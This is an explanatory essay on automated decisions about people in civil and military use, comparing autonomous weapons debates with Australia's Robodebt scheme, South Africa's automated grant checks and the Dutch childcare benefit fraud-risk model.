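# Automated decisions about people without human intervention, in civil and military use

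## What automated decisions are and what people object to in them

An automated decision is a decision about a person produced by a technical system, which may apply fixed rules or a model that has learned from data. Public bodies use such systems to calculate benefits and issue penalties. Companies use them to refuse credit, freeze accounts and screen job applicants, and armed forces have begun to use them in choosing targets. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, points out in *What is ADM?* (2026) that a decision can be fully automated without artificial intelligence (AI).

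Critics make much the same four complaints about all these uses: the systems treat people as data, they serve some groups worse than others, the people affected cannot understand them, and nobody is held responsible when something goes wrong. Automated Decision Research, the research team of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, compared the civil and military versions of these complaints in *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022) and argued that the civil ones strengthen the military ones.

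### Rules, scores and sensors

In the simplest kind of system, people write the rules and software applies them. A benefits agency turns its eligibility policy into code, or an employer has a program reject every applicant who lacks a required qualification. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that programmers can mistranslate the policy or make their own decisions where it is vague, and that the finished form may have no field for a fact nobody foresaw. They give the example of a system that assessed ill people for a state-provided carer. Where the form asked about foot problems, an assessor entered "none" for one person because that person was an amputee.

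The ICO would not call the most basic of these systems decision-makers. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it gives the example of a business that accepts only certain payment cards. The business has made the decision, and the automated system only carries it out. This distinction is reasonable for a card reader, but it fits less well for a long welfare rule, where a coding error can produce a result that no official chose. The wider sense of "automated decision" therefore includes fixed rules too.

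A learned score comes from a model that finds which features in past records correlated with some outcome, and uses them to give each new person a number or a class. One of the ICO's examples is a lettings platform that uses a person's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour to allow or block a lease. Some models, such as an essay grader trained on teachers' marks, copy earlier human judgements, while others predict an event, such as default on a loan.

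The decisions then depend heavily on what the designers chose to predict. Designers can seldom measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measured feature that stands in for another. Police forces, for example, have records of arrests but no full record of crimes. Barocas and colleagues describe a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that picked patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost to treat. Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit from the extra care. Inputs can also be proxies. For example, a gap in someone's work history may stand in for a disability.

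Another kind of system acts on what a sensor picks up. The military example is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch notes in *Killer Robots* that some have existed for years, within limits on their type, their area and how long they operate. Unlike a welfare computer, which works from a file on a named person, such a weapon usually has no file. It matches a shape, a heat signature or a way of moving against a target profile, and whoever fits the profile becomes the target, with no record that anyone could have corrected beforehand. Not all military systems work this way. Software that ranks people as suspected fighters from their phone records produces a learned score, and works more like a credit score than like an autonomous weapon.

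### How much a person has to do with it

The degree of human involvement in a decision varies. A person may decide using a machine's recommendation as one input among several, approve or refuse each output, or only have the power to intervene in a process that otherwise continues. There may also be no person involved at all. Software that recommends or ranks but leaves the formal decision to a person is a decision-support system. A decision is solely automated if no human takes a meaningful part in it before it takes effect.

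In war, a mistaken automated decision can kill someone. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, point out that an autonomous weapon causes harm directly when it misidentifies someone, whereas a decision-support system's mistake does harm only if a user acts on it. How much this need for user action protects people depends on what users do with the output.

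UK law now treats a decision as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in taking it. This test comes from Part 5, *Data protection and privacy*, of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British copy of Article 22, the GDPR provision that restricts solely automated decisions with serious effects. The ICO (2026) consulted until 29 May 2026 on draft guidance that explains what "meaningful" means. Under the draft, a reviewer must look at each decision while it can still change, weigh the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to alter the result. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count, and spot checks are not enough because some decisions go through without review.

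A formal approval can fall well short of that. For *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO looked at employers' use of automated hiring tools. Most employers believed they were using decision support, since a hiring manager reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In the ICO's case study, the tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. One manager using one tool can therefore make a human decision about one applicant and pass on an automated decision about the next, even if the product is labelled "decision support".

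Reviewers may fail because they lack the facts or the standing to disagree. They may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which researchers have measured in experiments. Or they may be short of time, which the ICO's list of criteria omits, although its hiring managers were under pressure from a high volume of applications. Full human review means that a person examines the machine's output and has the information, time and authority to change it. Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons in Geneva call the human part "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

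### The four objections

Digital dehumanisation is Stop Killer Robots' term for reducing people to data that others then use to make decisions that harm them. On this view, which draws on the philosophy of dignity, even a perfectly accurate system could wrong the person it sorts. Civil authorities have raised the same objection. The EU's expert group on AI, quoted by Automated Decision Research, asks for people to be respected as moral subjects, rather than treated as objects to be "sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated".

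Algorithmic bias means systematically worse errors or outcomes for one group of people than for another. Technical writers often use "bias" more neutrally. *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, defines it as deviation from a standard, so a system can be biased by one standard but not by another. For example, a model that ignores a legally protected trait may satisfy the law but predict less accurately. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) suggest that policymakers include unfairness in the definition by treating bias as skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different behaviour.

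Blanchard and Bruun trace bias to society, to data processing and algorithm development, and to how a system is used. Society's prejudices reach a machine largely through its data and its designers. Bruun and Bo warn that a system that checks a target area for civilians may not detect people in wheelchairs if its training data contain few of them. Designers may treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy, although migrant workers use them too. To illustrate bias that arises in use, UNIDIR imagines a weapon that works on open terrain but does not work properly in a crowded city, and a monitoring system that treats a score for uncertainty about someone's identity as the probability that the person is a terrorist.

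The phone-card mistake is a false positive, in which a person is wrongly flagged as a combatant. In civil use, the person is more often wrongly flagged as a fraudster. The wheelchair mistake is a false negative, and the closest civil example is the patient whose need the cost-predicting algorithm missed. In war, either mistake can contribute to a breach of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions.

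Transparency can mean knowing that a machine made a decision, how the machine works in general, or why it decided a particular case as it did, and these are easily confused. A bank could publish its whole scoring model without a customer learning why she was refused. An explanation has to address the individual case, because it is an account of how a person's data led to the decision, in terms that person can understand. The GDPR, in the passages that Automated Decision Research quote, obliges organisations to disclose that automated decision-making exists and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", but how far this duty covers a single refusal is open to argument. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, is more explicit. Its recommendation on AI calls for people to be able to challenge an outcome using plain information about the factors behind it. Explanations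 are useful in practice because people can hardly show that information was false if they don't know it counted against them.

Accountability means that a person or body must answer for a decision and that others can make them correct or repair it. It includes legal liability, where a court can find that someone broke the law and impose a penalty or damages. It also includes a duty to explain the decision to the person affected or to an overseer, and a duty to repair it by reversing it, restoring what it took away or paying compensation. In practice, settling one of these does not settle the others. A company may explain a decision fully but decline to change it. If a court finds nobody at fault for a death, someone must still decide who will tell the family what happened and who will compensate them.

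Barocas and colleagues note that software tends to disperse accountability because the decision seems to come from no one. In the extreme case, called a responsibility gap, no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine's behaviour came between a person's act and the result. A different and more ordinary problem arises when an agency is plainly responsible but declines to answer.

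### What speaks for automation

Automation saves time and money. The ICO lists quicker decisions on large volumes of information among the benefits, and adds that automation lets small firms run larger operations. According to Bruun and Bo, speed and scale attract armed forces for similar reasons. But these savings are hard to combine with careful review. Hiring tools exist to reduce human labour, as the ICO observes, so a manager who reads every application properly loses part of that saving.

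Consistency is a more principled argument for automation. Two people in identical circumstances may get different answers from two officials, or from the same official on different days. Barocas and colleagues count this as a form of arbitrariness and accept that automation helps to correct it, because software applies one fixed scheme to everybody. But a scheme can be applied consistently and still lack good reasons, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers.

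Human decision-makers also have known faults. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that human decisions are often so ambiguous that the legal system cannot tell whether anyone discriminated. An algorithm is specific, and with the right requirements in place, outsiders can examine its trade-offs. Bruun and Bo acknowledge that unconscious assumptions led military organisations to make decisions with terrible humanitarian consequences long before AI.

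Barocas and colleagues reply that a machine should be compared with a whole institution rather than a single fallible person. Because people are fallible, lenders, universities and public agencies require their decision-makers to follow rules and give reasons, and they allow appeals. A program that replaces the whole office can remove those protections along with the official's prejudices. This argument seems right for civil life but applies less well to war, where the corresponding protections are rules of engagement and a chain of command, and the person under attack could never appeal.

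### The claim that civil concern validates military concern

The 2022 report names no individual author. It was published by Automated Decision Research, a team at Stop Killer Robots, which is a coalition of more than 300 organisations formed in 2012 to seek a new treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. The coalition's *Research and monitoring* page says the team tracks states' support for such a treaty. In December 2021, nine months before the report came out, states had failed to agree a mandate to work towards any regulation at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which they discuss these weapons. The report argues for regulation, drawing largely on governments' own statements.

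The team identified forty states with published domestic AI policies and read many of these policies, along with texts from the EU, UNESCO, the OECD and others. It compared them with what states had said about weapons in the Convention's expert group and at the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. On bias, for instance, Mexico's national AI agenda calls biases and errors the Achilles heel of the technology, and in the military discussions Sierra Leone called for a ban on weapons that reduce people to data points through proxies such as weight, heat and movement. The team made the comparison by theme rather than matching each state's civil policy with its own military statements, so it cannot establish that any particular government is inconsistent. The team also acknowledges that the Global North is over-represented among the policies.

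Automated Decision Research concludes from this material that official recognition of the risks in civil life "should be taken as validation for parallel and related concerns in the military space". It argues, roughly, that governments already accept that automated decisions about people at home can be biased, opaque and unaccountable, and that systems that select people as targets raise the same worries, with more at stake and weaker oversight. On this reasoning, a government that takes these worries seriously when deciding who gets benefits has little ground for dismissing them in war. The evidence consists of what governments have written, which doesn't establish how similar the civil and military harms are.

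The UK has tied human responsibility for autonomous systems to how well military personnel understand them. France and Germany want developers, commanders and operators to understand a weapon well enough to predict and explain its behaviour. Automated Decision Research observes that these statements direct the explanation to the side using the weapon, while civil documents direct it to the person affected by the decision, so that they can contest it. The team wants the military debate to start from the rights of the people affected too.

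They concede, though, that much of the civil regulatory system would not work in military use. Transparency, explainability and third-party oversight are, in their words, "traditionally problematic in the military context", and they do not claim that civil regulation is sufficient even in civil use. They say the concern carries over, but they are far more doubtful about the safeguards, and they treat that doubt as a reason for new rules on weapons.

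## Welfare decided by data matching in Australia and South Africa

Data matching means comparing records that different bodies hold about the same person. Australia used it to collect welfare debts and South Africa uses it to refuse grants, both on a very large scale. Courts in both countries have ruled against the government, although the South African government has appealed. Neither system needed machine learning. The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, relied on simple division, while the South African checks look for signs of income in state databases and bank accounts. Both methods are far cruder than the machine-learned scores that Dutch authorities used to look for fraud.

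### How Robodebt made a debt

Under Australian law, a benefit depends on what the recipient earns each fortnight, so someone with irregular work may be entitled to a different amount every two weeks. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the government's benefits office. The tax office holds the figures that employers report for the financial year. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services used software to compare the two. Justice Murphy described the method in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

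The software spread the income in the tax record evenly over the fortnights under review, a method called income averaging, and compared the results with the earnings the person had declared at the time. If the averages suggested an overpayment, the department automatically sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income by a set date. When people did not reply, or could not explain the discrepancy with payslips and bank statements, the system treated the averaged amount as their actual earnings in every fortnight, recalculated the benefit and sent a demand for the difference.

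The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, described how Robodebt changed the department's matching of tax and benefit records, in passages that the lobby group Self Employed Australia reprinted as *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files for each year and could use legal powers to get information from employers. They averaged incomes only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the result was right. Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax figure as the main evidence of earnings, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it, and tried to keep staff out of the process. It also went back several years, starting with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The Commission thought staff had probably already found most of the real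 overpayments for those years, which would have left the software with files less likely to contain one.

### A worked example

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a tax year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and spends the second half of the year on benefit, truthfully declaring zero earnings in each of the 13 fortnights. Assume, to keep the sums simple, that a recipient loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight.

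If the department averages her income over the whole year, A$26,000 becomes A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, including those in which she had no job. The calculation then runs:

- supposed overpayment in each benefit fortnight: 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425
- supposed debt over 13 fortnights: 13 × 425 = A$5,525

She actually owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,077.50.

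Suppose that her neighbour earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hid it while on benefit for the same 13 fortnights. The neighbour's annual total is also A$26,000, but the neighbour does owe A$5,525. Because the annual figure is the same for both, telling the honest claimant from the dishonest one requires evidence about particular fortnights.

In practice, the department often averaged income over the employment dates supplied by the employer instead of the full year. With exact dates, the woman in the example would have had no debt. But the dates did not always match the time a person had worked, and even correct dates did not help casual workers whose hours changed from week to week. According to an expert's summary on the tax policy website Austaxpolicy, students also fared badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, and governments had changed the law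 more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. The errors therefore fell mostly on people who worked in the way the benefit rules encouraged, which fits the definition of algorithmic bias even though nobody had trained a model.

According to the extracts reprinted by Self Employed Australia, the department's pilot results had already implied that 60 per cent of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, because they relied on averaging.

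### Reversing the burden of proof

Normally, someone who claims a debt has to prove it. Under Robodebt, the department asserted a debt based on averaged income, and the recipient had to disprove it. People had to find payslips and bank statements from up to five years earlier, when they had no reason to think they would need them. The Federal Court of Australia heard that many had great difficulty doing so. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to compel people to produce these documents, so it could have obtained them itself.

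To charge the penalty lawfully, officials needed strong evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income. According to the Commission, they seem to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report something, and so they treated the average as evidence of misconduct as well as of the debt.

Collection was largely automatic too. A person still on benefit had 28 days to arrange repayment before the department withheld part of each payment. The department took money from former recipients' tax refunds and bank accounts, referred some of these people to debt collectors, and could stop a debtor from leaving the country. A Centrelink employee told a journalist in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that the person or their employer had already supplied. If that is right, human review as defined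 earlier was impossible even when an employee was involved in a case.

Officials told the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, that averaging was the best available evidence and that they used it only when the customer had not taken the chance to provide information. But silence was not good evidence of a debt. Justice Murphy described many recipients as marginalised or vulnerable and poorly equipped to challenge what the government told them. Someone in that position may ignore a letter, or pay a debt they do not owe.

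Matching records was a reasonable way to find cases to ask about, but the department then wrongly treated an unexplained mismatch as proof of a debt. By contrast, staff had assessed the debts of about 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people in the Robodebt class action largely from payslips, bank statements and other information those people supplied. Justice Murphy thought the claims of this group weak, and its members received nothing from the first settlement.

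### What officials knew

The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures appear in both of the Federal Court's settlement judgments; the Commission's totals are slightly lower. The Commission also knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department alleged they owed money. Internal reviews of individual deaths did not lead either department involved to examine the whole scheme.

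Those departments were Human Services, which ran the scheme, and Social Services, which was responsible for the policy. Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia quoted the Commission's findings about them at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services advised that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income, and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, received a briefing that said the proposal would need a change in the law. He agreed that the departments should develop it. By early March a draft for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

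The government expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and Morrison had publicly described himself as a "welfare cop on the beat". The Commission found that he knew the proposal still involved averaging, that he should have asked why the legal advice had apparently reversed, and that by not asking he allowed Cabinet to be misled.

By early 2017 the problems were public, and the Commission concluded that the government should then have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme. Instead, Social Services concealed its 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, who was investigating, and Human Services staff also misled him. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, knew that the department was sending out inaccurate debt notices. The Commission found that he abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

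Recipients who appealed often won. By 30 May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. But the government neither followed these decisions nor appealed to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone. A right of appeal can therefore correct individual errors without changing the rule that causes them.

### Repayment and blame

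The scheme ended after a test case. On 27 November 2019 the government consented to declarations that the debt in *Amato v The Commonwealth* was invalid. It later promised to cancel the averaged debts and refund what it had collected. In November 2020, on the day set for trial, it agreed to pay a further A$112 million, including legal costs, to settle the class action. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021 and declared that a debt was invalid if it rested solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a steady income.

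At that stage Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In 2024 two members of the class action used these documents to try to reopen the settlement. They wanted to claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

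The government settled again in September 2025. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Rowland called it potentially the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. People from whom it collected more than they owed can take a fixed A$1,750. Others with a debt based on averaged income can take A$1,000 if they show the demand caused them loss. Claimants may instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Some bereaved relatives can claim for the first time. No court tried the misfeasance claim, though Justice Beach thought the case for it was stronger from 2017 onwards.

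The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered and puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. In October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* said that fixed payments were due by March 2027 and that individual assessments would begin in mid-2028. Some people will therefore still be waiting more than a decade after the scheme began.

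Individuals have faced fewer consequences. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reported that by June 2024 the Public Service Commissioner had found that seven current or former officials had breached their obligations. The Royal Commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It agreed to reconsider after its inspector received more than 1,200 complaints, and published its findings on 11 March 2026.

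The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two of six officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services staff while they prepared the 2015 submission to Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission referred neither for prosecution because key admissions made during the inquiry were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

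They also judged Morrison more leniently than the Royal Commission had. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour, quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2026), did not accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. The two inquiries had different purposes, since the Royal Commission could criticise a minister for failing in his duties while the later inquiry was looking for corruption, but they also disagreed about what he should have noticed.

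Robodebt does not fit the idea of a responsibility gap. The software did what its designers intended, and investigators could trace the decisions behind it to named people. They had trouble because officials had hidden the relevant advice and because it is hard to prove what someone knew. The scheme was not too complex to understand either, since its calculation was simple division.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Agencies would have to offer a clear path to review, explain automated decisions in plain language and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also proposed a body to audit such systems. Publishing the rules would probably have helped most with Robodebt, since a specialist in social security law could have seen at once that averaging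 ignored the fortnightly test. In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa launched its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for people with no income and no other grant. It now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. According to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, the government at first estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group, and some 16 million received the grant. In April 2022 new regulations required people to apply online and, in many cases, made the results of the automated checks final. Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell to 5.6 million that year.

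One check counted deposits in the applicant's bank account as income, although a deposit might be a loan or money held for somebody else. The other check used government databases, which contained errors and outdated entries, so a person who had lost a job could still appear to be employed. Applicants could appeal, but again only online.

The state also applied a very low income limit, which excluded some people even when their records were accurate, so the fall to 5.6 million does not measure the number of mistakes. The number approved has since risen to about nine million. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the system in court and estimated how often it was wrong. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports their claims that the databases were wrong in 33 per cent of cases and that 99 per cent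 of appeals failed. Both figures come from litigants, but if they are roughly right, the appeals can't have been correcting many of the errors. The same groups estimate that the online-only rule shuts out about 14 per cent of eligible people and that 10 to 15 per cent of approved applicants go unpaid each month, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026).

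In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled for the campaigners. He found the online-only process irrational and illegal, and the bank and database checks unlawful. He also ordered the government to plan increases to the grant and the income limit. His most serious finding, on motive, was that the authorities had stayed within budget "by reducing the uptake of deserving and qualifying people" through procedural barriers (quoted in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*, 2026).

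According to Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, the government presents the checks as due diligence, meant to keep out people who do not qualify. She accepts that such checks are standard practice, but objects that the Treasury fixed the budget without estimating how many people were in need, and that officials then added barriers to keep the numbers down. There is a good case for automated checks when millions of people apply for a small grant, because a full interview could cost much of what the grant is worth. That is a reason to check by machine first, but it does not justify making the result final.

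The other argument is affordability. The regulations limited payments to the money set aside for the grant, and the Treasury maintains that the country cannot afford to comply with the ruling. Nine million grants of R370 a month cost about R40 billion a year, and paying all 18.3 million people in the original estimate would cost about R81 billion, before any increase. The constitution also lets the state extend social assistance over time, so a court has to take limited resources seriously. But a shortage of money is only a reason to pay fewer grants, not to refuse one to a person because her sister sent her a loan. The state could openly set a lower income limit and apply it accurately, so that voters could see the choice it had made.

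The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, as reported in Bizcommunity's *Sassa's R370-a-month grant has its day in the Supreme Court of Appeal*.

### A false debt and a false refusal

A false debt is a false positive, while a false refusal can be described as a false positive for income or a false negative for need. A false debt may be easier for the person affected to recognise, because it comes as a demand for a stated sum and she may know that she declared her earnings correctly. A refused applicant may not know which deposit or database entry counted against her. Someone without internet access may never apply, and would then have no decision to appeal against.

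The two cases also differ in who should bear the burden of proof. A state that claims a debt should have to prove it, so Robodebt reversed the normal rule. Someone who applies for a grant usually has to show that she qualifies, which is reasonable. But once South African officials treat the check as final, an applicant has no effective way to do so. Lack of income is hard to prove in any case, since no document records the absence of a job.

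Both errors save the government money at first, which weakens its incentive to look for them. Australia had a record of whom it had charged and how much it had taken, so it could calculate refunds once it admitted the mistake. Restitution works less well when the state wrongly refuses a payment, because it has taken nothing to return. It could pay the missing months later, but that would not undo the hunger, and R370 is less than the R414.86 that Daily Maverick paid for a basket of 14 basic foods in June 2026. Armed forces also act on records that may be out of date, and a person killed because of one has no chance to correct it and cannot be compensated.

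## Fraud-risk scoring in the Netherlands

A fraud-risk score ranks people by how closely they resemble others whose claims turned out to be wrong. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a model that produced such scores to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff would check. Unlike Robodebt, the model did not calculate debts. During those years the authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Most of the parents whom the state now recognises as victims do not appear among those the model selected.

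### How the model chose claims

The Dutch state covers part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96 per cent for the poorest. It pays in advance and settles the exact amount later, so parents may have to repay some of the money even when nobody has done anything wrong. From 2011 the government took an increasingly hard line on fraud, especially after the "Bulgarian fraud" of 2013, in which a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

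The finance ministry explained the model to parliament in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Staff gave the model thousands of past claims, marked correct or incorrect, and a few dozen indicators, such as income, number of children, type of childcare and distance from home. The software calculated which indicators best separated the two kinds of claim and weighted them accordingly. For example, if claims involving childcare more than 10 kilometres from home were more often incorrect, a long distance raised the score.

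Every month the model gave each new or changed claim a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and over 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for.

The model therefore predicted mistakes rather than fraud, although a parliamentary inquiry found in 2024 that the authority had confused the two. The share of the cost that parents paid themselves was a strong indicator, because officials found more errors among those who paid little. These were mostly people on low incomes, who received the largest benefits and had the most to lose from a correction.

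### Nationality in the score

One indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Applicants with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. Not being Dutch raised the score but was not enough on its own for a claim to be selected. According to the ministry, the designers included the indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud and because staff found that foreign applicants sometimes had trouble with the process and made more mistakes. The second reason concerns people who needed help with a form, but the authority used the indicator to decide whom to investigate.

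In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled this use of nationality unlawful because less intrusive data would have served the purpose. It also ruled the practice discriminatory because the distinction was out of proportion to its aim. Even if the indicator did predict errors at first, that was not enough to justify using it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the practice racial profiling, arguing that it treated foreigners as more likely to do wrong because of what others in their group had done.

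The tax authority dropped the indicator for childcare in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict errors. But another indicator in the model measured how long ago the applicant had received a citizen service number. According to the ministry's documentation, its purpose was to show how long someone had been in the country, which makes it a proxy for foreign origin. Officials first drew attention to this in a later letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). The letter also reported that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among the roughly 79,000 people whom staff had checked because of the model.

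The model kept learning from the claims it had selected, which can create a feedback loop. Suppose two groups of 1,000 parents each make errors in 10 per cent of claims, and officials check 200 claims from the first group and 50 from the second. They will find about 20 errors in the first and 5 in the second. Anyone who only counts errors will think the first group makes four times as many and check it even more. Dividing the errors found by the claims checked gives 10 per cent for both groups.

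A model trained on both correct and incorrect claims can learn what share of each group's checked claims are incorrect, so checking one group more often does not necessarily inflate its scores. The Dutch model also received some claims that staff had picked at random. Its weight on nationality shrank over the years as it received more correct claims from foreign parents.

None of this helps if the checks are biased. If officials are stricter with one group's paperwork, or one group struggles with the language of the letters, the records will contain more "errors" for that group and the model will reproduce them. The ministry admits that officials wrongly cut benefits when parents had not sent documents or the authority had not filed them properly. Such cases presumably went back into the model as examples of incorrect claims.

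### From a flag to ruin

The officials who checked the selected claims did not know the score or the reason for the selection. They had the power to approve a claim and compared it with the legal requirements themselves, so these were not solely automated decisions. Hiding the score had the advantage that officials could not defer to it. But they also could not tell a parent why the authority had selected her, or notice that the model was selecting the wrong people.

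Most parents more urgently needed to know what was wrong with their claim. Officials could have told them, but according to Amnesty International, parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer.

Amnesty International also writes that selection immediately suspended a parent's benefit. The ministry says instead that a new claim could wait for months, but someone already receiving benefit kept the old amount while officials considered the change. The data protection authority also describes a delay in paying the new amount. Whichever account is right, the worst harm came later, when officials found a fault.

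They read the law as all or nothing. Suppose a nursery charged €12,000 a year, of which the state advanced €10,800 and the mother had to pay €1,200. If she paid only €1,000, she lost her right to the whole benefit and had to repay the €10,800, whereas a proportionate correction would have concerned only the missing €200. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result.

If an official also marked her as a fraudster, any debt above €3,000 automatically added the label "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without anyone examining her conduct. Parents with this label could not repay in instalments, so she would have had to repay the full €10,800 at once. Amnesty International describes families who lost their homes or jobs, and marriages that broke up under the strain. It also says that the tax authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud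 detection, which rewarded officials for large claims whether or not they were right.

### How much the model contributed

The first parliamentary inquiry, the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie kinderopvangtoeslag, published its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. According to a summary by the tax news service Nextens, the inquiry found that the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority had all failed, and that parents had not stood a chance for years. Van Nispen (2024), presenting the findings of the later inquiry, put much of the blame on the legislature. The law left parents with the financial risk of estimating their own income and had no hardship clause allowing officials to depart from the rules. Its Article 26 was unclear and contributed to the all-or-nothing approach.

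The best evidence on the model's share in the childcare scandal comes from *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits service that two outside professors validated. The model selected nearly 93,000 claims, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for housing benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. The claims came from more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 were also recognised victims of the scandal. That is roughly 13 per cent of the 43,000 victims recognised today, though the 5,500 is an older count and may have grown.

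The study also compared 600 childcare claims that the model had selected with 600 that officials had checked because the benefit was large. Both samples had the same mix of outcomes. Excluding people the researchers had chosen because they were victims, 146 of 500 people in the model's sample and 145 of 500 in the other were recognised victims.

Officials treated both groups badly in similar ways. The law required them to send a reminder before stopping a benefit. When parents had not fully answered the first letter, officials sent a reminder in only 71 of 221 cases from the model and 14 of 197 from the comparison group. The model's cases fared worse in one respect, as officials marked the parent for manual checks of every future change in 233 of them, compared with 186 in the comparison group.

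The service was investigating itself and did not examine whether any individual decision was right. But the figures suggest that without the model, officials would have checked other parents, chosen by the size of their benefit or by a tip-off, and the same rules would have ruined many of them. Under a proportionate law, a parent wrongly flagged by the model would have faced a delay and a request for documents. The law and the officials who applied it account for most of the financial ruin.

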